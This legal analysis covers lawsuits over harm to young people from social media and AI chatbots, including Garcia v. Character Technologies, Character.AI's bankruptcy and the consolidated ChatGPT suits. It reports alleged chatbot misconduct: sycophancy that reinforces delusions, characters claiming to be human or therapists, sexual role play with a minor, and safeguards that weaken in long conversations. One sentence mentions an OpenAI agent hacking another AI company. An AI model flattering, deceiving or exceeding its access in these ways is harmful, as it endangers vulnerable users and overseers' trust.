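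Judge Kuhl relied mainly on a 2019 decision by the California Supreme Court. After a huge gas leak forced residents to move away, nearby businesses lost customers and sued. Nobody doubted that some had suffered badly, but the court rejected their claims because it couldn't find a sensible limit on who should be paid and for how long. Kuhl saw the same problem with the districts' claims. If public schools could recover their costs, private schools and colleges could demand the same, and employers could claim for days missed by adults who had become addicted as teenagers. Children's claims are easier to limit because each child can sue only for their own injury.

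Courts do make exceptions. A California notary who mishandled a will had to compensate the woman who should have inherited, because the purpose of the work was to benefit her. Florida's Supreme Court let commercial fishermen sue over pollution that harmed marine life, because the state had licensed them to fish in those waters. The districts had no comparable relationship with the social media companies.

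The school districts also tried to show physical damage, because the economic loss rule doesn't bar claims for it. Brevard County described a school sink that someone had torn almost off the wall, leaving footprints on it. Judge Kuhl thought the companies might have foreseen that their platforms would make children depressed or addicted, but not that a child would react by jumping on a sink. The link was much more direct for TikTok "challenge" videos, which the districts said had encouraged students to steal urinals and smash floor tiles. But Section 230 barred that claim because the damage came from the content of the videos.

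The districts' other claim was public nuisance, which schools had used successfully against companies that sold vapes. Judge Kuhl rejected this claim too, because districts don't become addicted to social media themselves and the addiction doesn't physically injure them, Insurance Journal reported. In discussing negligence, she had noted that vapes, unlike social media, left waste on school property.

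The districts appealed. At a hearing on 21 August 2026, the appeal judges questioned whether negligence law lets schools recover costs that arise from harm to their students, according to Dinzeo (2026), in *California court questions schools districts' bid to recover social media costs*. In November, the court refused to revive the claims, agreeing with Judge Kuhl that the four districts couldn't sue for negligence or nuisance, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Goldman had thought the claims "overreaching" from the start and predicted in 2024 that Kuhl's ruling would survive.

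Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took a different view in the federal litigation. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, she considered the districts' claims under the laws of 19 states and found that most of their losses weren't too remote from the companies' conduct. In February 2026, she let Breathitt's case go to trial, pointing to evidence that the companies had tried to target schools or their students (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). A company that deliberately seeks users in classrooms can more easily foresee that teachers will have to deal with the results.

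The districts can also argue that without these suits, nobody will recover the cost. A girl who sees a private therapist can claim the bills as damages, but she has no bills to claim if she sees a free school counsellor, whom taxpayers have already paid for. That seems a real gap, though it doesn't settle which other organisations could sue. Judge Kuhl thought that courts shouldn't bend the usual rules to make up for the protection Congress had given online services, writing that this policy "cannot be an excuse for twisting general common law principles".

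The November decision matters most for districts that sue under California law, including those in federal court, because federal judges generally follow state appeals courts on questions of state law. It is less of a threat to districts in other states, because a California court's reading of Florida law doesn't bind a judge in Florida, and Kentucky's law wasn't part of the case. The decision doesn't affect children's own claims or stop a state from suing on behalf of the public, as New Mexico did.

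### How many verdicts tobacco and opioid companies faced before settling

Tobacco and opioid companies both reached general settlements after very few trial defeats.

Smokers had sued tobacco companies since the 1950s and almost always lost. In 1988, a New Jersey jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer, but an appeals court overturned the award. A Florida jury awarded another smoker, Grady Carter, $750,000 in 1996. Two years later, the largest companies reached their $206 billion settlement with 46 states. No jury had decided any of the states' suits. Minnesota's came closest, but the state settled separately in May 1998, just before the jury was due to deliberate.

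The opioid companies also settled early. In 2019, an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million, but the state's Supreme Court later overturned the ruling. Hours before opening statements in the first federal test case, several companies settled with two Ohio counties for $260 million. In July 2021, Johnson & Johnson and three drug distributors agreed to a nationwide settlement worth up to $26 billion. No jury had yet found against an opioid company in the suits by states and local governments.

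By that standard, one verdict for Kaley and another for New Mexico are enough, and Meta has already settled with nearly every state. But the major tobacco and opioid settlements were with governments. The 1998 tobacco settlement left smokers to bring their own cases, and some were still doing so decades later. Families suing over social media could likewise wait a very long time for a general settlement, or never get one.

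### The role of internal documents

Internal documents helped turn the tobacco litigation in the plaintiffs' favor. In 1994, thousands of pages leaked from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, including a 1963 memo in which its top lawyer called nicotine "an addictive drug". Two years later, Carter's lawyers showed some of them to jurors. Until then, the industry had mostly won by arguing that smokers knew the risks and chose to smoke anyway. That argument was much harder to make once jurors could see what the companies had known about addiction and kept to themselves.

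In the opioid cases, one sales manager became notorious for an email comparing the demand for pills to the demand for Doritos. Shipping records were probably more important, because they showed how many pills the companies had sent to small towns.

The Meta emails in Kaley's trial are closer to the tobacco papers, since both concern what senior people knew about a risk, but the science behind the emails was weaker. By 1963 there was already strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas Margaret Gould Stewart had no comparable evidence when she warned Meta about beauty filters.

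The 1998 tobacco settlement also required the companies to publish millions of pages of their documents online. The settlements with S.J. and K.D.B. are confidential, and both cases ended during jury selection, before the plaintiffs' lawyers could show a jury any new emails they had found.

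## The Character.AI case

The best-known suit over an AI chatbot and a teenager's death also ended in a confidential settlement. Before the settlement, a federal judge in Florida ruled on whether a chatbot could be a defective product and whether free speech law protected its output. Megan Garcia filed the suit in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, against Character Technologies, which ran the app Character.AI, the company's two founders, and Google.

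### What a companion chatbot is

A companion chatbot is software that holds open-ended conversations while playing a character, such as a friend, a partner or somebody from a novel. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Character.AI users can choose an existing character or create one by typing a name and a description.

Suppose a girl creates a pirate character called Captain Mary who likes riddles, and mentions one evening that her dog is ill. The app gives the model the pirate's description and the conversation so far, and the model writes a reply that fits both. When the girl comes back the next day, Captain Mary may ask about the dog, a question that no person wrote and no other user will see.

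Instagram's ranking software chooses among posts people have already made, whereas a companion chatbot writes its own content and can use whatever the user has confided. Kaley had to wait for other people to like her photos, but a chatbot answers every message at any hour. Garcia (2025), in testimony to a US Senate committee, objected to a chatbot memory that builds "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

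Character.AI advertised "AI that feels alive" and had more than 20 million monthly users by 2025, according to the *Litigation Case Study* by the Center for Humane Technology, which supports Garcia.

### Sewell Setzer and his mother's claims

According to Garcia's complaint, Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were romantic and sexual. Within a few months he was spending more time alone in his room and had left his school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters. He died in February 2024.

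His parents had taken him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about Character.AI and thought social media was causing his problems. This supports Garcia's claim that families didn't know about the risk, but the defendants could also have used it to suggest another cause to a jury.

Garcia complained about four main aspects of the design:

- **Human-like characters.** They wrote hesitations such as "Uhm", and three dots appeared as if someone were typing. Many insisted that they were real people. In the original *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), her lawyers said that AI developers give their systems human qualities "to obfuscate between fiction and reality".
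- **Sexualised role play.** The characters engaged in it with a minor, and users had no way to exclude indecent content.
- **No effective age check.** App stores rated Character.AI as suitable for 12-year-olds until August 2024, and the app didn't confirm users' ages.
- **A weak response to suicidal statements.** Sewell sent the characters numerous messages about suicidal thoughts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, a law firm's note on the case. Garcia said the app lacked the safeguards to get him help.

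The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit. Like Judge Kuhl in 2023, she had to assume that the allegations were true. The table lists her main answers from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), which she signed on 20 May.

| What the defendants argued | What Judge Conway decided |
|---|---|
| The app is a service, not a product | It is a product for claims about the app's design |
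| They had no special relationship with Sewell, so they owed him no duty of care | They owed a duty because they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
| Garcia hadn't shown that she monitored his technology use or read warnings | She didn't have to; she said she would have kept him off the app if she had known the dangers |
| Nothing deceptive had harmed Sewell | Garcia alleged that he believed the characters were real |
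| Their conduct wasn't outrageous enough for a claim of intentionally inflicting emotional distress | She agreed and dismissed that claim |
| The First Amendment bars every claim | She wasn't prepared to accept this yet |

### How far the app was a product

American courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and they have rejected product liability claims over violent video games and the *Dungeons & Dragons* rulebooks. But Judge Conway also relied on the Florida decision about Lyft's app that Judge Gonzalez Rogers had cited in 2023. That court treated the app as a product because the complaint was about its design, not the information in it.

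Conway divided Garcia's claims in the same way. Failing to check users' ages or let them report problems was a matter of design, so product liability could apply, but the ideas a character expressed were not a product. Morrison Foerster's title goes too far when it suggests that software in general has a new legal status. *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, a note from another law firm, Winston & Strawn, describes the ruling's limit more carefully.

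The characters' human manner is hard to classify. The three dots are part of the app's display, but "Uhm" is part of a message. Conway counted these mannerisms as design choices and reasoned that Sewell's harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That is a loose test, since everything a chatbot writes depends on its design. If lawyers could use it for every harmful reply, the exception for ideas would cover very little.

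The missing age check fits her distinction better, but Garcia would still have had to prove that a check would have made a difference. A 14-year-old might have lied about his age, as Kaley did at eight.

Judge Kuhl, by contrast, rejected strict product liability in Kaley's case, partly because a social media platform adapts to each user, but let the claims proceed as ordinary negligence. A chatbot adapts even more, so her reasoning would probably have defeated Garcia's product claims too. Conway instead examined the alleged defects separately from the content, citing Judge Gonzalez Rogers's federal social media ruling, which had taken a similar approach. Conway applied Florida law and Kuhl applied California law, so the two decisions do not conflict.

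### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

Character Technologies argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the characters' messages. Companies can't usually rely on other people's rights, but Conway allowed it here. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend young men's rights against a law that made them wait longer than women to buy beer.

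The company then had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It compared its characters to video game characters and to conversations on social media, both of which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that the company had to explain how a chatbot resembled those things. Courts protect video games because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music, and the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" did the same.

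Conway relied on a question that Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in *Moody v. NetChoice*. If people design an algorithm to remove posts that support a particular view, it carries out their choice. But if they ask an AI to remove anything "hateful" and let it determine what that means, it is less clear that a person has made an expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI looked more like the second example.

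The free speech group FIRE complained in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the judge had performed "only a cursory analysis". The complaint has some merit. She accepted that users have a right to receive speech, and a reader can value a poem without caring whether a person wrote it. People at the company also chose how to train the model, and users wrote descriptions of the characters they wanted.

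Conway said only that she wasn't ready to call a chatbot's output speech "at this stage", so the company could have raised the defence again with more evidence. Even if it had won that point, it might still have lost the case, because the First Amendment doesn't protect everything a company says.

The speech argument also had a drawback for the company, because if the messages were its own expression, it would be harder to argue that Section 230 protected them as someone else's content. Conway's order doesn't discuss Section 230.

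### How Google stayed in the case

Google said it neither made nor distributed Character.AI. But its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on chatbots at Google, which refused to release their model, LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in November 2021 to start Character Technologies. Google later supplied the company with computing power, and in August 2024 it made a $2.7 billion deal to license the technology and rehired both men.

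Garcia had two ways to hold Google liable. The first treated Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a factory that supplies the latch for a kettle can be liable if a defect in the latch causes a burn, or if the latch is sound but the factory played a substantial part in fitting it into the kettle in a way that made the kettle dangerous.

Conway said Google wouldn't be responsible just because Character Technologies used similar technology that Google had already made public. But Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property, and that the app couldn't have worked without Google's chips. If true, those allegations could make Google responsible for a component.

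The second route was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. To show knowledge, Garcia pointed to research by Google employees on the dangers of the company's models, including the risk that people would read too much meaning into their output. As for substantial help, Google could cite a 2023 Supreme Court decision that Twitter hadn't aided the terrorist group ISIS merely by letting it use the site like anyone else. Conway thought Google's services were different because Google had adapted them to one customer's needs.

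The aiding claim looks weaker than the component claim. Google could have known that LaMDA might mislead people without knowing that another company's app was harming teenagers. Garcia would have needed documents or testimony to show that Google knew about the harm. But keeping Google in the case was valuable to her whether or not she could have proved that, because Google could afford a large settlement.

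### A settlement and no verdict

On 7 January 2026, all the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle. Kaley's trial was due to begin less than three weeks later. *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety* (Miller, 2026) contrasted the decision to settle with that of the social media companies preparing to face a jury.

The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In February, an Orlando law firm demanded a share of the fees and said nobody had told it about the deal, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Garcia didn't drop her claims until 15 October 2026. She dropped them "with prejudice", which means she can't bring them again. The court file doesn't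 include the terms of the deal.

ABC17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The Texas suit was filed in December 2024 on behalf of two families. Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta sued in Colorado in September 2025 over the suicide of their 13-year-old daughter. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of the court files, describes a "global settlement" with numerous claimants, which a California probate court approved in July 2026.

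Garcia's case therefore produced a ruling on the pleadings but no verdict. Judge Conway decided that most of the claims could proceed, assuming the allegations were true, and no court decided whether they were. Other judges can follow her reasoning but don't have to, and no appeals court reviewed it. Moen found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

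The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by Garcia's lawyers, called the decision "truly historic". It helped their case because the defendants now faced handing over documents and perhaps going to trial. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, expected it to encourage more suits but thought such early wins might offer plaintiffs "false hope".

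### New limits for under-18s

In late October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day. It also said it would estimate users' ages with its own software and outside tools.

This was a much bigger change than Meta accepted in its settlement with the states, which still lets teenagers scroll for two hours a day. Character.AI removed the main activity on its app for a whole age group before any court had ordered it to. But the rule protects only children the company can identify.

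Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried and failed to reproduce some of the behaviour Kentucky had complained about. That is mildly encouraging, though one journalist's test can't show what happens across millions of conversations.

### Kentucky's suit and the bankruptcy

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026, the day after the families' settlement became public. He alleged the company had marketed the app as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and material about self-harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), the state also says some chatbots imitated characters from *Paw Patrol* and *Sesame Street*, and others called themselves therapists and gave minors mental health advice.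 Bot Mutiny found no ruling on these claims.

Kentucky is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation. As in New Mexico, the state doesn't need an injured plaintiff. Other states have since sued OpenAI over ChatGPT.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The lawsuits clearly contributed, but the company didn't say how much they had cost, and it had also barred teenagers from its main service.

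Bankruptcy pauses most private suits against a company. A state can usually continue a consumer protection case, but may struggle to collect any penalty. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI reported a winning bid of over $32 million for the platform and $20 million from Disney for a licence and some other assets. At $2,000 per violation, penalties for 26,000 violations would total $52 million, about as much as both bids together. The New Mexico jury counted 75,000 violations by Meta.

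The sale also raised the question of what would happen to the conversations. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that 42 attorneys general had tried to block the sale. They said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The first offer was $10 million and put no privacy limits on the buyer, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

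By 2 December, the company was promising that no under-18s' accounts or data would go to the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December. The company can leave out only the accounts it knows belong to children, so even if it keeps its promise, the chats of a 14-year-old who had passed as an adult could still be sold.

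## The lawsuits against OpenAI and the use they can make of the verdict

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is now the main target of lawsuits over chatbots. By 1 December 2026, a San Francisco judge was overseeing 33 suits by users and bereaved families, and at least ten states had sued separately. Some of the lawyers also worked on Kaley's case. Four months before the verdict, one of them, Rachel Lanier, was among those who asked the California courts to group the ChatGPT suits.

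### From one family's suit to 33

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that they also alleged OpenAI's systems had detected how serious the conversations were but hadn't ended them.

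That November, two of the groups behind Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI filed seven more cases against OpenAI, for six adults and one teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide, according to Fortune (2025). *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the ages of the five people who died in the first eight cases as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three of the five were adults, so their families can't rely as heavily as Kaley did on the argument that a company should protect children.

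In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself. Fortune (2025) described the suit as the first to link a chatbot to a homicide.

OpenAI wanted one judge to handle the cases together. The Raines and Adams's estate objected, but the other plaintiffs agreed with OpenAI. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court sided with OpenAI and grouped 12 suits (*Order Re*, 2026). He also put all 12 on hold until a new judge took over, so the Raines lost much of their head start.

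In August, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The group had grown to 33 suits by December, but no jury had heard any of them. The two sides were still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

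Soelberg's own estate is suing OpenAI in federal court. OpenAI argued that this suit was too similar to the state case over his mother's death, but Judge Richard Seeborg let it continue in April 2026, without deciding whether the company had done anything wrong. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as doubting that the state case would resolve everything.

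One of the newest plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, a civil engineer from Lebanon. His son Mathias began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and died by suicide in April 2026, aged 15. Habib alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, raised dark ideas without prompting, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. Habib's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say Mathias had no history of mental health problems.

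### What the plaintiffs say is wrong with ChatGPT's design

In their request to group the cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers listed features that they said made people psychologically dependent on ChatGPT. The table lists these features, and a further complaint about long conversations, next to their nearest equivalents in Kaley's case.

| Complaint | What ChatGPT allegedly does | Closest complaint in Kaley's case |
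|---|---|---|
| Agreement, or "sycophancy" | Endorses what the user already thinks or feels | Likes |
| Memory | Stores personal details and uses them in later conversations | Ranking based on past behaviour |
| Human-like warmth | Writes as if it cared about the user | None |
| Prompts to continue | Ends replies with a question or an offer to do more | Autoplay and infinite scroll |
| Weakening safeguards | Becomes less reliable about refusing or redirecting in long conversations | Weak age checks |

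Probably the most important complaint is that the chatbot agrees with users too readily, and it concerns how OpenAI trains its models. Suppose a man writes that his neighbours are listening to him through his kettle. The chatbot could praise him for noticing, or it could ask what else might explain the kettle's clicking and suggest that he talk to his sister. If users tend to prefer the first kind of reply, and OpenAI trains the model on those preferences, the model will produce more replies like it.

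Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The company said it had begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened an existing check on flattery. It also admitted that before the release, some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off.

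The complaint about long conversations also has support from OpenAI, which acknowledged in a post on the day the Raines sued that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in them. For instance, ChatGPT might suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide but give a harmful answer many messages later. A model generates each reply from the conversation so far, so after several hundred messages its input is very different from the short exchanges that companies use for much of their safety testing.

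It is less clear that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking. Instagram shows more adverts to someone who stays longer, whereas ChatGPT carried no adverts before 2026, and each extra message cost OpenAI money to process. But people who use ChatGPT every day are more likely to pay for a subscription, so the company still had a reason to encourage daily use. The plaintiffs will need documents to show that this motive affected the design.

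### OpenAI's defence and its safety changes

OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said ChatGPT hadn't caused it. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts going back several years, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had broken its terms of use, which require under-18s to have a parent's permission.

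The 100 messages could help either side. They show that ChatGPT didn't simply ignore the danger, but they also suggest that it detected the danger more than 100 times and kept the conversation going. Sending such messages while continuing the conversation isn't obviously reasonable care.

The argument about the terms of use is weaker. Kaley won even though she was below the minimum age when she joined both platforms, and OpenAI could easily have foreseen that teenagers would use ChatGPT without asking their parents.

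OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break about three weeks before the Raines sued. Since their suit, it has added parental controls and started estimating users' ages. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and in August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said in October that some of these protections didn't work as intended and that OpenAI should limit ChatGPT to adults until they did, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

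These changes may not help plaintiffs much. California generally doesn't let them cite a later safety improvement to prove negligence, because that might discourage companies from making improvements. However, the state's Supreme Court held in 1974 that this rule doesn't apply to strict product liability. This is one reason the families want the court to treat ChatGPT as a product.

*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI also says teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or similar purposes. An average that low can still include a few very heavy users. If 95 teenagers spend five minutes a day and five spend three hours, for example, the average is just under 14 minutes.

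### The states' suits

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while hiding serious risks, and claims that ChatGPT causes "behavioral addiction and cognitive harm". PPC Land reported that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. If a jury there counted 75,000 violations, as a New Mexico jury did in the state's case against Meta, the maximum penalty would be $750 million.

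On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states use the same outside lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about a product that they say gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, as other states had accused Meta of doing.

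Some of the states' complaints have nothing to do with teenagers. The states cite a July incident in which one of OpenAI's AI agents hacked into another AI company. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want changes to ChatGPT and financial penalties, and that some want a court to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values. Nothing in Kaley's case supports such an order. Her jury could only award money, and the New Mexico judge wouldn't even order Meta to change its ranking algorithms.

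California sued OpenAI in November over its safety claims and the risks of its models, calling the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). New York was leading a separate 42-state investigation of the company.

### Who has compared ChatGPT with Instagram

Several commentators have connected the chatbot suits to the cases against Meta, but not always to Kaley's verdict. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article based on reporting by the newsletter Platformer, mentions her case as a sign that juries are increasingly willing to blame platforms for their design. But it treats New Mexico's case as the closer model for the states' suits, because the states are mostly suing under consumer protection laws and may only need to show that OpenAI misled people.

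Bernard and Hendrix saw the "playbook against Meta" in the claims about agreement, imitation of emotion and children's data. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) compares the OpenAI cases with the families' suits, which raise many of the same disputes about Section 230 and what counts as a product.

The verdict in Kaley's case doesn't bind Judge Schulman, but a published decision on appeal would, because California's trial judges have to follow the state's appeals courts. If the Court of Appeal accepts Judge Kuhl's reasoning on negligence in such a decision, the ChatGPT plaintiffs can cite it as binding law.

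### Duty

Before a jury can consider negligence, a judge has to decide whether the company owed the injured person reasonable care. Judge Kuhl found that social media companies owed young users that care, and Judge Conway in Florida found the same for Character.AI. OpenAI's users should be able to make the same argument, since the company designs ChatGPT and can foresee that some people will confide in it during a crisis.

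People who never used ChatGPT will find it harder to sue OpenAI. A woman is suing the company over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which two people died. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. California has required therapists since 1976 to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, but a court would have to extend that duty considerably to cover a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Kaley's case doesn't help plaintiffs like this woman, because Kaley used the platforms she sued over.

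OpenAI also calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its court filings. If Judge Schulman agrees, the strict liability claims will probably fail, as they did before Judge Kuhl. The families could still win on negligence claims, as Kaley did. In 2025, two US senators introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

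### Features and words

Kaley's jurors had to disregard the posts she saw and consider only features such as autoplay. This distinction is much harder to apply to a chatbot. If every ChatGPT conversation were about dogs, the follow-up questions and the memory would still keep some people talking for hours, but ChatGPT's tendency to agree would be mostly harmless. That tendency becomes dangerous when a user says that his family is plotting against him or that he wants to die. Most of the harm that the plaintiffs describe came from what ChatGPT wrote, not from how the app delivered it.

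The plaintiffs can reply that they are challenging ChatGPT's general tendency to agree with people rather than particular sentences. OpenAI changed that tendency when it altered the training, and changed it again when it withdrew the update. That makes the tendency look like a design choice, even though users encounter it only as words.

National Law Review also points out that a defect is harder to identify in a language model than in Instagram. A programmer writes the code that makes Instagram load more posts, but nobody programs a language model to give a particular reply, and even its developers can't say exactly why it produced one word rather than another. But the families may not need to explain the model's inner workings. They could instead show that one version of ChatGPT gave dangerous replies much more often than another version that OpenAI could have used.

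The suits already lend themselves to that comparison. Zane Shamblin's parents link his illness and death at 23 to the upgrade to GPT-4o, according to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a note on the case by the law firm McGuireWoods.

### Warnings

Kaley's case may be most useful to the plaintiffs suing OpenAI on failure to warn. She won on that claim without proving that Instagram was a product. In October 2024, Judge Kuhl told lawyers for the social media companies that this kind of claim isn't strictly limited to products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Addiction Bid Gets Skeptical Judge Hearing* (2024). OpenAI might therefore not be able to avoid a failure-to-warn claim by calling ChatGPT a service.

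OpenAI can say that ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam Raine to seek help. But a message about a crisis line addresses the user's own condition. It doesn't replace the missing warning to families that ChatGPT tends to agree with people and that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

The plaintiffs would also have to show that someone would have acted on a warning. Charbel Habib told KQED that if his son had known of a risk, "he wouldn't have touched it", but like Kaley's mother, he was speaking in hindsight. A man who already believes that ChatGPT is revealing secret truths to him might ignore any warning, but his wife might act on it.

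### Knowledge

Kaley's lawyers had years of internal emails, while the ChatGPT plaintiffs are still early in collecting such evidence from OpenAI. Those who sued in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". Those warnings could be as damaging as Meta's emails about beauty filters if the plaintiffs find them and they concern a specific risk that senior people discussed.

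Some of the evidence the plaintiffs need is already public. OpenAI's statements about flattery and long conversations are easier to use than an employee's joke in a chat, because the company approved them. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. That December, attorneys general wrote to AI companies to demand better testing and clearer policies on overly agreeable chatbots, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

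Adam Raine died four months before OpenAI published a post describing the problem with long conversations, so his parents need evidence of what the company knew earlier. Mathias Habib died eight months after it was published, so his father can use the post itself to show what the company knew. But OpenAI can answer that it disclosed the problem and worked on it, which is hard to reconcile with the malice, oppression or fraud that punitive damages require. Meta's position was worse because its employees had discussed risks in private.

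### Causation and the conversation logs

ChatGPT keeps a record of what the user wrote and what it replied. Kaley's jurors had no comparable record of how autoplay or a notification had affected her years earlier. In a ChatGPT case, lawyers can often establish who first mentioned suicide, how the replies changed over the months, and what the chatbot wrote on the user's last night.

Experts can go further by giving the same conversation to different versions of the model. Suppose they run it 100 times on each. If the user's version gives a dangerous reply 40 times and a more cautious version does so five times, the design probably affected the reply. This is close to the experiment that Kaley's expert couldn't name, in which only the feature changes. But it can't show what the user would have done after reading a better reply. OpenAI would also have to give the experts access to models it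 has withdrawn.

The logs also help OpenAI. It used Adam Raine's messages to argue that his suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT. In another suit, a man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. An illness like his gives jurors another explanation for the harm, but California holds careless defendants responsible for harming an unusually vulnerable person, even if a healthier one would have been fine. As in Kaley's case, making an existing condition worse can be enough for liability.

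Families suing OpenAI over a suicide face a problem that Kaley didn't, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which can break the chain of causation. A California appeals court held in 1960 that a careless defendant is generally liable only if the carelessness left the person unable to control the suicidal impulse. Families can establish liability more easily if the defendant meant to cause serious distress, but that intent would be very hard to prove against OpenAI.

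Four of the first eight suits try to strengthen the negligence claim by citing criminal law. If a defendant breaks a law meant to keep people safe, a court can presume it was careless. One of the laws they cite makes it a crime in California to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. It is hard to show that OpenAI acted deliberately, because nobody there saw these conversations as they happened, and it is doubtful that software can intend anything.

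### What studies of chatbot users can show

The number of suicides among ChatGPT users is poor evidence that ChatGPT causes suicide. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. The families need other evidence that a chatbot can do this kind of harm, and there is much less of it for chatbots than for social media.

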